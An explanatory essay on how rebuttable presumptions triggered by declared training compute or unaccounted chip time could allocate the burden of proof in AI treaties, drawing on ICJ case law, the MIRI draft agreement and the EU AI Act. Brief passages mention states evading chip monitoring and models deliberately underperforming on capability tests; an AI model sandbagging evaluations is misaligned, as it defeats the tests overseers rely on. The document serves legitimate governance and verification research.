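# Rebuttable presumptions triggered by compute and chip-monitoring data in AI treaties

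## Training compute, chip monitoring and the difficulty of proving a breach

Under a rebuttable presumption, once one side in a dispute has proved a certain fact, the tribunal must accept a second fact unless the other side disproves it. Many legal systems, for example, treat a person who has been missing for seven years as dead until somebody shows otherwise. The same device could help to enforce a treaty on artificial intelligence (AI), particularly one that limits the computation used to train any single AI model and monitors the chips that do the work. The draft agreement of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, would do both. People who favour such limits fear that more capable models could help someone build weapons of mass destruction or could escape human control.

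No treaty of this kind was in force in December 2026. The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). In November, their presidents agreed to establish basic guardrails for managing AI safety, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Britain wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during its 2027 presidency, and the four guardrails proposed in the Prime Minister's Office's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026) include independent checks on developers but no limit on computation.

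### Training, inference and FLOP

A model like the one behind ChatGPT is a very long list of numbers called parameters, which are set by training. The computer starts with random values, processes a batch of text or other data, measures the error in the model's predictions, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce it. It repeats this with new batches for weeks or months, on thousands of specialised chips that constantly exchange results. The whole process is called a training run. Using the finished model, for example to answer a chatbot user's question, is called inference and leaves the parameters unchanged. Between the training run and inference comes fine-tuning, a shorter period of further training that shapes how the model behaves. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes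 the same three phases. It adds that the balance between them is shifting, and that with newer "reasoning" models, the computation used for inference may matter much more than it used to.

The field's word for computing hardware, and for the work it does, is compute. Researchers count the work in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One operation is a single sum or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. Training compute is the total number of operations that go into training a model, and an outsider has to work it out by multiplication:

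training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of the peak achieved × seconds

Nvidia's H100, for some time the standard chip for AI training, peaks at about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the arithmetic training most commonly uses. Ten thousand of them running for 90 days at 40 per cent of peak therefore perform about 10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ operations, or roughly 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Half as many chips reach the same total in 180 days, so a chip count alone doesn't establish how much compute a training run used. Even when the chips and dates are known, an estimate can be wrong by a factor of two if it is unclear whether the cluster ran at 20 or 40 per cent of peak. Because clusters contain different chips, analysts compare their size in H100-equivalents, so 20,000 chips that are half as fast as an H100 count as 10,000 H100-equivalents.

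### Why the drafts limit compute

Drafters worry about what a model can do, but a treaty cannot easily limit abilities directly because nobody can reliably predict them before training. Developers can forecast fairly well how a model's average error will fall as compute grows, but not which skills it will gain, and tests can measure those skills only once the model exists. Even then, the tests leave doubts. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, many properties of the most advanced models are hard to verify even for the people who built them, and the methods for studying a model's inner workings cannot yet satisfy an outside party.

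Compute, on the other hand, can be declared before a training run begins, because the developer has to plan it. The board gives other reasons for basing checks on compute. Advanced models cannot do without it, and the amount used to train them has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Large clusters take up space and draw power. Unlike data or code, which anyone can copy, a chip is in one place at a time and a government can withhold it. Supply is also concentrated, as TSMC alone makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips.

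Compute is a convenient measure, but it is only a proxy for danger. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in the RAND working paper *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, warn that even a robust check that a model was trained with fewer than X operations would not show whether the rule addressed the concern behind it. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same number of operations, and Harack and colleagues plan for that progress to be fast. A fixed limit will therefore allow more capable models over time, while still catching large runs that pose no threat. Harack and colleagues also assume that developers will be able to spread one run over many distant data centres at little cost, so checks would have to cover small sites too.

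If a treaty bans every training run above a certain number of FLOP, proving that a run exceeded that number proves the breach, and no presumption is needed. If the treaty bans something else or allows exceptions, a high FLOP count is only a sign of a breach and can be misleading.

### What a treaty body could see

The easiest information to obtain is the state's own declaration, a formal report to the treaty body of a training run, a facility or a set of chips. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a version in which the developer gives notice before training a highly capable model, and the company that supplies the computing power verifies the notice before granting access. Declarations would be accompanied by a chip register, a list of AI chips and their locations that inspectors can compare with what they find in the building. A monitored chip is a chip on the register whose use somebody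 observes or records.

Instruments can also monitor how chips are used. A power meter shows when chips are working and roughly how hard. A bandwidth monitor shows how much data passes between them, which can help identify a large training run because its chips generally exchange far more data than chips answering separate queries. Technicians could fit tamper-detecting versions of both to existing data centres, but the board points out that these devices cannot verify anything inside the computation. A network tap intercepts the data itself, so that a device both sides have vetted can look for discrepancies with the declared use. The chips could also log their own activity. Baker and colleagues rate this as the most transparent option, but with severe security problems, since the verifier may have no reason to trust the chip's supplier.

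Re-running a declared workload is the most direct test. The verifier repeats part of the declared run, using the same code and data, on a separate cluster under physical guard. If the results match, the declaration holds for that part. The operations in the declared workloads must also add up to the total implied by the power readings. A determined cheat would try to design code and data that pass the repeat test while hiding something else, and Baker and colleagues list detecting such fakes among the unsolved problems.

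People are the remaining source of evidence. Inspectors can visit, interviewers can question engineers and compare their stories, whistleblowers can come forward, and intelligence agencies will keep gathering information as they already do. None of this needs new technology. According to Baker and colleagues, how well it works depends on how many accomplices a violation takes and how loyal they are.

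Very little of the technical equipment is ready. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get round both on-chip and off-chip methods until much more research is done. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computation could not be verified if states adopted them today, but could be after five years of serious effort. Experts' estimates for verification built into hardware, as summarised by the UN board, ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility. Those assessments date from 2025, but *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper with American and Chinese co-authors, still describes mechanisms of varying maturity that need more research and testing. A treaty signed soon would have to rely on declarations, people and rather coarse measurements.

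### The problem of proof

Suppose one state accuses another of secretly training a model above the limit. Under the ordinary rule, the accuser must prove the case, but the logs, code, data and engineers are all in the accused state. Satellites and spies can find a large data centre and estimate its power supply, but Harack and colleagues conclude that a state cannot reliably learn from outside what computations another state is running, so the accuser needs the accused state's cooperation.

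The other party may refuse for reasons unrelated to a violation. An army that depends on AI chips will not want a rival to know where they all are, and a government that has exaggerated its strength will not want inspectors to find out. Refusal alone is therefore poor evidence of guilt, but a treaty could still attach consequences to it. Baker and colleagues mention that a treaty could presume that refusal indicates a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or make the refusal itself a procedural violation.

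Proving a breach remains difficult even with access to the machines, because the same chips serve permitted and prohibited work. A cluster that could train a forbidden model can also answer chatbot queries, fine-tune a permitted model or run a climate simulation. Harack and colleagues note that workloads are very difficult to classify reliably, even with substantial data on how the hardware is being used and even when nobody is trying to hide anything. A gap in the records may also have an innocent cause, such as a broken sensor.

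A treaty could reverse the burden of proof and require the accused state to prove its innocence, but showing that something did not happen is usually harder than showing that it did. Harack and colleagues call this the asymmetric burden of proof for negative claims. They note that the established way to prove possession of nuclear weapons is to detonate one. A state can prove that it has a capability by demonstrating it, but a state without the capability has no equivalent demonstration to offer. It can give a credible account of what a known team of researchers has been doing, but it will struggle to show that no other team exists. It can also produce its laws and enforcement record, but a suspicious rival will reply that secret orders may contradict them.

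Verifiers cope with this partly by starting from declarations, which are definite claims they can test. Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking declared uses and ruling out undeclared ones. Checking declared uses means confirming that the models and outputs were produced as the state claims, and that the models, data and code have the properties they should have. Re-running suits this well. Ruling out undeclared uses is different because there is no such claim to test. Verifiers have to confirm that declared work accounts for all the activity of the known data centres, and then that nobody has a hidden data centre or a large scattered collection of chips.

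A search for undeclared uses can succeed because the number of chips is finite. Harack and colleagues reason that the more of a state's known capacity its declared work explains, the less can be left over for anything prohibited. The remainder is unaccounted compute, meaning chip time that monitoring shows somebody used, or could have used, and that no declared workload explains. Even a small percentage can be a large amount of compute. If a state has 100,000 H100-equivalents on the register and can explain 98 per cent of their time over a year, the other 2 per cent is equivalent to 2,000 chips running all year. At 40 per cent of peak, those chips would perform about 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly as much as the 90-day run on 10,000 chips in the earlier example. A developer might not be able to combine this scattered time into one run, but if training can be spread out with little penalty, a treaty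 body could not dismiss the possibility.

The sum also doesn't cover chips that never entered the register, so secret production would make it inaccurate. Harack and colleagues still see some reassurance, because the money and skilled people that a country puts into known chip production are not available for secret production, which allows a rough estimate of how large the hidden part might be.

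For known chips, at least, the accounting means that a state need not prove directly that a prohibited run never took place, which it cannot do. It can instead use records that its accuser lacks to show what those chips were doing in a given week. Some doubt will always remain. "There is no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification," US Secretary of State George Shultz testified in 1988, in support of the treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. The drafters of a compute treaty therefore have to decide beforehand which side the doubt counts against. Under a rebuttable presumption, it would count against the state with the records. A training run above the limit, or monitored chip time that no declared workload explains, would count as a breach unless that state showed that the computing was permitted.

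## What a rebuttable presumption does to the burden of proof

A rebuttable presumption links two facts. The accuser has to prove the trigger, which lawyers call the basic fact, and the tribunal must then accept the presumed fact. In contract law, for example, if a company proves that it correctly addressed and posted a letter, the court presumes that the letter arrived. The company needs no direct evidence of arrival, which it would rarely have. The recipient can attack the trigger, perhaps by showing that the secretary who supposedly posted the letter doesn't remember doing so, or can accept that the letter was posted and give evidence that it never came.

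Méndez, in *Presumptions and Burden of Proof* (2003), uses the example of a posted letter to compare Californian and US federal law, and first distinguishes presumptions from inferences. An inference is a conclusion that judges or jurors may draw if the evidence makes it reasonable, whereas a presumption is one they must draw. Jurors who know only that somebody posted the letter could reasonably doubt that it arrived, but if the law presumes arrival and the recipient offers no evidence, they must find that it did.

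In a compute treaty, a declared training run above the limit could trigger a presumption that the run trained a prohibited model. The accuser would then have to prove only the size of the run, which the accused state's own declaration would usually establish.

### Production and persuasion

The phrase "burden of proof" covers two burdens. The burden of production is the duty to put forward some evidence on a point, and a party that offers none loses the point at once. The burden of persuasion is the risk of losing if the tribunal remains unconvinced after hearing everything. A presumption always shifts the burden of production, but American lawyers have long disagreed about whether it should also shift the burden of persuasion.

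James Thayer argued in 1898 that a presumption should not shift the burden of persuasion. On this view, if the law presumes that a posted letter arrived, the recipient can remove the presumption by testifying that no letter came. The jurors are then never told about the presumption, and the sender must still persuade them that the letter arrived. They may infer this from the posting, but they don't have to. Half a century later, Edmund Morgan replied that the reasons that justify making a party produce evidence also justify making that party bear the risk of failing to convince the jury. Méndez illustrates Morgan's version with a speeding driver who injures somebody. Once the victim proves that the driver broke a speed limit meant to prevent such injuries, California law presumes negligence, and the driver must convince the jury that the speed was reasonable in the circumstances.

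Lawmakers have disagreed about whether a presumption should shift the burden of persuasion or only the burden of production. The US Supreme Court proposed a federal rule that would have shifted the burden of persuasion, because its advisers thought Thayer's version gave presumptions too "slight and evanescent" an effect. Congress rewrote the proposal, and Rule 301 of the Federal Rules of Evidence now shifts only the burden of production. The Indiana Rules of Evidence use almost the same words but add that a presumption continues to have effect after contrary evidence comes in. In California, some presumptions shift the burden of production and others shift the burden of persuasion.

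Whether a presumption shifts only the burden of production or also the burden of persuasion would matter a great deal in a compute treaty, because an accused state can nearly always produce some evidence. If only the burden of production shifts, a sworn statement from an engineer that the run trained a permitted model might be enough to rebut the presumption. Drafters who want doubt to count against the state have to write into the text that the burden of persuasion shifts too.

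### One run under seven rules

Suppose a treaty sets a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, and a state declares a run of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would take 10,000 H100s about nine days at 40 per cent of peak performance. The state says that the run trained a model that designs new proteins for use in medicines or industrial enzymes. A rival suspects that it trained a general-purpose model that can write, program and plan. The state produces samples of its training data and demonstrates the model. The rival replies that the state could have prepared both for the hearing, and points out that most of the project's engineers used to build chatbots. The tribunal considers the two accounts equally likely.

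The treaty's rule then decides who wins. For the presumptions, the adverse inference and the lower standard of proof, we assume that the treaty forbids only general-purpose models above the limit.

| Rule | What the tribunal has to decide | Winner if the evidence about the model is evenly balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuttable presumption that shifts persuasion | Has the state shown that the model was for protein design? | Accuser |
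| Rebuttable presumption that shifts only production | Has the accuser shown that the model was general-purpose, now that the state has produced evidence? | State |
| Plain ban above 10²⁴ FLOP | Was the run above the limit? | Accuser |
| Conclusive presumption | Was the run above the limit? | Accuser |
| Licence requirement | Did the state have a licence for this run? | Accuser if there was no licence |
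| Adverse inference | Has the accuser shown that the model was general-purpose, counting any refusal to hand over records? | State |
| Lower standard of proof | Has the accuser met the reduced standard? | State, unless even odds are enough |

Under a plain ban on training runs above the limit, the state could prove that its run trained only a protein model and still lose the case. A conclusive presumption, which no evidence can overturn, has the same result. The treaty nominally forbids only general-purpose models, but the tribunal must treat every run above the limit as having trained one. California's Law Revision Commission, which Méndez quotes, regards conclusive presumptions as rules of substantive law more than rules of evidence.

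A conclusive presumption leaves judges more room to make exceptions than a flat ban does. California law conclusively presumed, within certain limits, that a husband was the father of a child born to the wife he lived with. In one case, another man who was the biological father invoked the presumption to avoid paying child support. The court refused to apply it because doing so would have defeated its purposes, which included protecting children and making sure that individuals supported them. A tribunal might similarly refuse to apply a conclusive presumption to an obviously harmless protein model.

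Under a licence requirement, the treaty body examines a state's plans before the training run, and a state that trains without permission is in breach even if everybody agrees that the model only designs proteins. If the treaty body were undecided about the plans, the result would depend on who bore the burden of proof, which would normally be the applicant. Under a rebuttable presumption, the state needs no permission and may train first and defend itself afterwards, at its own risk.

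An adverse inference is a conclusion that a tribunal may draw against a party that withholds evidence. If the state in the example had refused to show its training data, the judges could have counted the refusal against it, and because the rest of the evidence was so evenly balanced, that might have decided the case. But they wouldn't have had to, and if the state had opened all its records, there would have been no refusal to draw an inference from. A presumption, by contrast, applies as soon as the accuser proves the trigger, however cooperative the accused has been.

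Lowering the standard of proof leaves the burden of persuasion with the accuser but reduces the evidence needed to meet it. Suppose that after the hearing the tribunal puts the probability that the model was general-purpose at p. If the accuser has to show that this is more likely than not, the tribunal finds a breach when p is above 0.5. If the state has to show the opposite by the same standard, the tribunal finds a breach when p is 0.5 or more. The two rules differ only when p is exactly 0.5. Real tribunals don't calculate p, and in practice a tie means the judges cannot tell whether the model was general-purpose, which may happen often when most of the evidence is secret.

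Shifting the burden of proof changes many more outcomes when the standard of proof is stricter. Suppose the accuser had to show that the probability of a breach, p, was above 0.95. If the treaty instead made the state show that it was more likely than not innocent, the state would lose the cases with p between 0.5 and 0.95, which it would otherwise have won. If the state had to prove its innocence to the same 0.95 standard, it would lose unless p was below 0.05. A clause under which a tribunal presumes a breach "unless the state shows otherwise" therefore needs to specify the standard of proof for the rebuttal.

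A recent genocide case shows how much can depend on the standard of proof. In November 2026 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court for disputes between states, held by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide against the Rohingya. It was the first such ruling against a state, according to AFP's *ICJ condemns Myanmar for the genocide of the Rohingya* (2026). *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained* (2026) reports that the majority was "fully convinced" that Myanmar's forces intended to destroy a substantial part of the group. The six dissenters did not doubt that there had been serious human rights violations, but thought that forced displacement or collective punishment could reasonably explain them. If The Gambia, which brought the case, had needed to show only that genocidal intent was more likely than not, a reasonable alternative explanation would not have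 been enough to defeat the claim. The judgment, *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026), covers the burden of proof, the standard of proof and Myanmar's failure to cooperate under separate headings.

### The default in international courts

If a compute treaty had no rule on proof and a dispute reached the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the accuser would start with the burden of proof. In the *Bosnia Genocide* case, the Court called it well established that a party asserting a fact must prove it (International Court of Justice, 2007). The Court also declined to reverse the burden in *Croatia v. Serbia* and in the *Pulp Mills* dispute over river pollution.

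By default, the party that asserts a fact must prove it. This applies to both sides, so a treaty's wording can affect who has to prove what even without a presumption. If the treaty banned all runs above 10²⁴ FLOP except those that train protein-design models, a state accused of breaking the ban would be the party asserting that its run fell within the exception, and the tribunal might well expect it to prove this.

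An accused state can come under pressure to answer even when it has no legal duty to prove anything. Myanmar complained that The Gambia's list of "indicators" of genocidal intent, such as extreme brutality and sexual violence, created a presumption that Myanmar would have to overturn by proving an absence of intent. Just Security's *Proving Genocide* (2026), written during the hearings, argues that this confused a legal burden with a tactical choice. The indicators were evidence from which judges might infer intent. Myanmar could answer them or stay silent and run a higher risk of losing, but if the evidence was unpersuasive, the claim would fail even without an answer. Under a presumption that does shift the burden of persuasion, a state that stayed silent would lose as soon as the accuser proved the trigger.

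### Corfu Channel and Bosnia Genocide

In a compute dispute, the accused state controls most of the evidence. The ICJ faced the same problem in *The Corfu Channel Case* (1949). In October 1946, two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and by Britain's count 44 officers and men died. Britain argued that two Yugoslav ships had laid the mines with Albania's help or consent, and hardly tried to prove that Albania had laid them itself. It called a former Yugoslav naval officer who said he had seen mines being loaded. The Court held that so serious a charge required more certainty than this evidence provided.

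Britain's remaining argument was that Albania must at least have known about the mines. The Court would not presume this from the fact that the mines were in Albanian waters. It held that a state in that position may have to give an explanation and cannot simply reply that it knows nothing, but that control over territory does not by itself shift the burden of proof. Such control does affect how the injured state can prove its case, because that state often cannot obtain direct evidence from inside the other's borders. The Court therefore allowed Britain "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence", provided that the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt.

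The Court then relied on circumstantial evidence. Albania had been watching the strait so closely that it had fired towards British cruisers in May. When Britain swept the channel in November and found the minefield, Albania protested about the sweep but not the mines, and it never opened an investigation. Court-appointed experts estimated that laying the mines had taken at least two hours, and the nearest mine was 500 metres from the shore. When the experts sent out a small motor ship without lights on a moonless night, observers at one of the Albanian look-out posts clearly saw and heard it. The judges concluded that nobody could have laid the minefield without Albania's knowledge, and by eleven votes to five they held Albania responsible for the explosions.

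Judge Zoričić disagreed because he thought the inferences were too weak. The experts had assumed normal weather and properly manned look-outs, but nobody knew which night the ships had laid the mines. Albania's odd behaviour afterwards might have reflected its new government's inexperience.

*Corfu Channel* would help an accuser if power readings, chip purchases and engineers' movements all pointed to the same hidden training run. It would help much less with the protein-design run. The same chips, electricity bill and staff fit both accounts of the model's purpose, so an inference from them would leave plenty of room for doubt.

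The judgment is also an early example of how the Court treats a refusal to hand over evidence. The judges asked Britain for the orders given to its ships, and Britain declined, citing secrecy. Article 49 of the Court's Statute requires the Court to take formal note of any refusal, but the Court drew no conclusion from the missing orders beyond what the ships' conduct suggested.

Nearly sixty years later, the same issue came up in *Bosnia Genocide*. Bosnia and Herzegovina accused Serbia and Montenegro of responsibility for genocide during the war of the 1990s. The records of Serbia and Montenegro's Supreme Defence Council were among the most promising evidence, but Serbia and Montenegro produced them with passages blacked out, citing military secrecy and national security. Bosnia asked the Court to demand full copies. It also argued that Serbia and Montenegro's refusal to provide them should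 reverse the burden of proof on some points, especially on whether the alleged acts were attributable to Serbia and Montenegro.

The Court did neither. It observed that Bosnia already had extensive evidence, especially from the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, and added only that it had "not failed to note" Bosnia's suggestion that it might draw its own conclusions. Bosnia's representative, Sakib Softic, gave the same account of the refusal in IWPR's *Could Key Records Have Altered ICJ Ruling?* The Court still required "fully conclusive" evidence, both that the acts had been committed and that they were attributable to Serbia. It found that Serbia had failed in its duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica, but not that it had committed genocide or been an accomplice.

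In *Dissenting Opinion of Vice-President Al-Khasawneh*, Al-Khasawneh (2007) called the majority's explanation worse than its failure to act. The documents would probably have clarified intent and attribution, which were the hardest points to prove. He thought the Court should have responded to the refusal by either shifting the burden or allowing the freer use of inference that it had promised in *Corfu Channel*. The argument is persuasive, since a state that can redact its records without penalty has a strong reason to do so. But the dissent did not change the ruling, so a state accused under a compute treaty could cite both judgments and withhold its training logs unless the treaty set a different rule.

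### Reasons for shifting the burden

The usual reasons for a presumption are that the trigger makes the presumed fact likely, that the accused holds the evidence, and that one kind of error is much worse than the other. They don't all support the same kind of presumption. Méndez explains that California normally treats probability and access to evidence as grounds for shifting only the burden of production, and requires a further reason of public policy to shift the burden of persuasion. Morgan would have let all these reasons count towards shifting the burden of persuasion too.

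The simplest justification for a presumption is probability. Most correctly addressed letters arrive, so it saves time to assume that a particular one did. If nine out of ten runs above 10²⁴ FLOP trained general-purpose models, presuming that a given run did so would be right nine times out of ten before anyone offered evidence. The main objection is that nobody knows the proportion for the runs that would come before a tribunal. A government secretly training a forbidden model has little reason to declare the run's true size. Declared runs above the limit may therefore come mostly from states with nothing to hide, and the presumption would then be wrong most often about states that report openly.

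Of the reasons for a presumption, access to evidence fits compute treaties best. It's easier and fairer to ask a state for its own records than to make a rival obtain them by spying. But the state may have innocent reasons for withholding them. Britain and Serbia both pleaded military secrecy, and a court could not tell from the plea alone whether the papers were damaging. The protein-design laboratory might have trained its model on a drug company's confidential results. To rebut the presumption, it would have to show these results to inspectors who might include a competitor's nationals, and the rival could still say the files were fake. Access is a good reason to make the state produce some evidence, but a weaker reason to rule against it when what it can safely produce leaves the tribunal undecided.

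The unequal harm from the two kinds of error is the policy reason that could justify going further. If a tribunal wrongly clears a run that produced a dangerous model, the harm could be enormous and irreversible. A laboratory wrongly presumed in breach because its permitted computing met the trigger might lose some money and a few months. Presumptions can rest on policy even when the presumed fact is unlikely. California presumes that a person not heard from in five years is dead, although many such people are probably alive, because families need to settle estates and get on with their lives.

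The objection is that this argument assumes how much harm a false finding and a missed violation would each do, and governments that disagree about the danger of advanced AI will disagree about that too. Any formula for weighing the two harms will depend on these disputed estimates. A false finding can also do more damage than a few months' delay, because rival governments may impose sanctions or start forbidden training runs in the belief that another state already has. The ICJ has also treated the seriousness of an accusation as a reason to demand more proof from the accuser. Drafters who defend a presumption by pointing to the scale of the danger would therefore be asking judges to lower the standard of proof for serious accusations, which judges have so far raised.

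## Presumptions triggered by declared training compute

A trigger is easiest to prove when the accused state has declared it, because the accuser then needs no evidence from satellites or informants. Several draft treaties and the European Union's AI Act attach legal consequences to the size of a training run. The consequences differ widely, and of these texts only the AI Act pairs a presumption with a procedure for rebutting it.

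### What the MIRI draft presumes

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) presents MIRI's draft agreement with a commentary on each article. Article IV bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of an existing model that uses more than 10²³ FLOP. Runs of 10²² FLOP or less need no permission. Before a larger run within these limits starts, the state must report it to the treaty's technical body, supply the training code, let officials examine the data under supervision, and obtain permission.

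Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the lower threshold of 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the upper threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, so hobbyists are unlikely to cross the lower one by accident. The upper threshold is low by commercial standards. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had already passed it by mid-2025.

The 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP protein-design run in the earlier example would therefore breach Article IV unless the technical body had authorised an exception. Up to this point, the draft combines a flat ban with a licence requirement, and neither needs a presumption.

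The presumption is among the definitions in Article II. AI development that violates the limits in Article IV and that the technical body has not explicitly authorised "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". The draft defines artificial superintelligence as AI so far beyond human ability that it could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity.

An accuser has to establish that a run broke the limits before the assumption applies, so the assumption adds only a conclusion about the run's purpose. A comparable traffic rule would require a court that found a driver had been speeding to assume that the driver was fleeing the police.

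Such a presumption is useful because purpose is hard to prove. A government secretly trying to build superintelligence would deny it, and its engineers might truthfully say that they had only been making a better chatbot. Purpose also matters legally, because Article XII of the draft allows states to take "Protective Actions", which can include military force as a last resort, where there is credible evidence of activities aimed at superintelligence in violation of the limits. The presumption would let a state rely on credible evidence of the violation without separate evidence of the aim.

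Article II contains no "unless" clause. An accused state can dispute the trigger by showing that the run was smaller than alleged or that it had permission. If that fails, the state has no way under the draft to show that it was designing proteins or that a company in its territory had miscounted. The more natural reading is that the assumption is conclusive, since the draft does not provide for contrary evidence or set a standard for judging it. A lawyer for the state could still argue that "assumed" leaves room for such evidence, because drafters who wanted a conclusive rule could have written one.

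Article XI, which sets out the procedure for disputes, specifies neither a burden nor a standard of proof. An accused state must acknowledge a complaint within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. An Executive Council can then ask for documents, hold closed technical sessions and decide whether there was a violation. The Council's first members would be the United States and China, and its decisions need consensus, so either could apparently block a finding against itself, while other states could not.

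Article XII does not oblige anyone to wait for a ruling from the Council, which reviews protective actions for necessity and proportion. Scher and colleagues hope the short deadlines will persuade states to wait. If states did not wait, the assumption about purpose could help justify an attack before the accused state had explained itself.

The draft also uses the word "presumption" in a sense borrowed from export control. Sales of AI chips between member states have a "presumption of approval", and sales to non-members a "presumption of denial". These phrases guide officials deciding on an application and do not establish a fact about anybody's conduct.

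### Who loses when the inspectors don't answer

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is an earlier version of the agreement, published on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about superintelligence by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It has the same presumption about purpose and the same compute limits. The important difference is that a state needs permission for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

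In the online draft, the state reports the run to a new international agency, and the run counts as approved if the agency does not respond within 30 days. The agency can extend this period repeatedly by giving notice that it needs more time, though the state may appeal against excessive delays. The later draft requires written approval from inspectors representing the United States and China, who must be present at the training facility. Either side may withhold approval or demand changes. Article IV sets no deadline and does not require reasons for a refusal. MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement keeps the requirement that both countries' inspectors approve.

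Suppose a Brazilian institute wants to train a weather model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP. It submits its code and data, but no official reads them. Under the online draft the institute can start after 30 days, while under the later draft it must wait until two foreign inspectors have signed. If one inspector has doubts but cannot explain them, the agency must act on them under the online draft, whereas the institute must resolve them under the later one.

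The rule has an effect similar to a burden of persuasion because it determines who loses when nobody has reached a conclusion, though it is not strictly one, since no tribunal is weighing evidence. The change could also widen the assumption about purpose. If the institute started the run after 30 days of silence, the online draft would treat it as approved and therefore within the limits. Under the later draft, the run would be unauthorised and would breach Article IV. The institute's weather model, though half the size of the banned runs, would then arguably count as an attempt to create superintelligence.

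The stricter rule makes sense to people who think one mistake could kill everybody, because under the looser one an overworked agency could let a dangerous run through by missing a deadline. But the stricter rule also gives two rival powers a veto over everyone's medium-sized AI projects. A Chinese inspector could hold up an American drug company's model to help a Chinese competitor, and an American inspector could do the reverse. A deadline with a right of appeal, or a duty to give reasons, would make such obstruction harder without treating silence as consent.

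The later draft also has the technical body share details of declared runs with the United States and China, whereas the agency in the online draft keeps them to itself unless it finds a violation. However, the later draft bars inspectors from removing data or storage devices from the training facility.

### Showing safeguards and passing audits

Other proposals use compute thresholds without presuming anything about a state. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes banning the development, possession and use of AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP. For systems between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP, each state would have to make developers and users "show that they are following appropriate regulations and safeguards", such as security requirements and outside audits. This puts a burden of proof on developers, but the proof is owed to their own government and concerns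 good practice.

Miotti's treaty handles disputes between states separately. The parties would consult each other and settle the dispute by negotiation or other peaceful means, with no rule on who must prove what. States would report the amount and location of large concentrations of chips, but the treaty does not require them to declare individual training runs, so there would often be no declared compute figure to trigger a presumption.

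Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. Passing a compute threshold would trigger an audit of the model and of the developer's management and information security. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. If the institutes had to find an unacceptable risk before ordering a pause, any doubt remaining after the audit would benefit the developer.

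Experts disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues contrast Righetti, who assumes that policymakers will have to prove that a model is dangerous, with Miotti and Akash Wasil, who want developers to supply "affirmative evidence of safety". Such evidence is hard to produce, because small changes in the wording of a test can alter a model's score, and nobody can list every way in which a model might cause harm. The UK's AI safety institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

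If a treaty presumed that every large model was dangerous, hardly any developer could prove otherwise, so the presumption would be conclusive in practice. A developer has a better chance of proving what kind of model it trained, because the code, the data and the model's behaviour are all evidence of that. Tests can also help with narrower points. Righetti argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but that a model that passes is not necessarily dangerous. A model that can answer questions about biology, for instance, may not be able to help a novice build a weapon. A state could therefore use failed tests in its defence, provided that inspectors could rule out deliberate underperformance.

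None of these treaty proposals contains a full rebuttable presumption of breach, in which a declared training run triggers the presumption and the state has a defined way to disprove the presumed fact. Recent American and Chinese work by Shih and colleagues, on how to turn governance goals into claims that a verifier can check, does not contain one either.

### The EU's working presumption

The EU AI Act binds companies, including foreign ones, that offer AI models in the European Union. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text as amended up to July 2026, a general-purpose model "shall be presumed to have high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. Ten thousand H100s running at 40 per cent of peak performance would pass that threshold in about a month.

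The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. A model that has them is classed as a model "with systemic risk", and its provider has extra duties, such as testing the model, reducing its risks and reporting serious incidents. A company can lawfully train a model of any size, including one above 10²⁵ FLOP, if it carries out these duties, whereas a treaty presumption of breach would assume that the state had done something forbidden.

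The European Commission's *Article 52* sets out the rebuttal procedure. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. With the notification, it may submit "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, does not present systemic risks. The provider bears the burden of persuasion, so if it cannot show that the model lacks such risks, the Commission must reject the arguments and the classification stands.

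The Act's compute trigger creates a presumption about a model's capabilities, but Article 52 lets the provider argue about risk. Suppose a company uses 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train an inefficient model that performs far below the most advanced ones. It can dispute the presumed capabilities directly. Another company might have a very capable model and argue that something else about it keeps the risk low. Article 52 expressly describes only an argument about risk, although weak capabilities would be good evidence of low risk. A treaty could avoid this uncertainty by using the same words for the presumed fact and for the fact that rebuts it.

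A provider planning a large training run will often know before the model exists that the run will cross the threshold. Its arguments against the presumption are due with the notification, when it may have only a training plan, results from smaller models and a forecast. The strongest evidence, from tests of the finished model, may come after the deadline.

Article 52 allows providers to request a reassessment if the Commission designated their model on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. They must wait at least six months and give new reasons. The article has no equivalent provision for a provider whose arguments against the compute presumption have failed.

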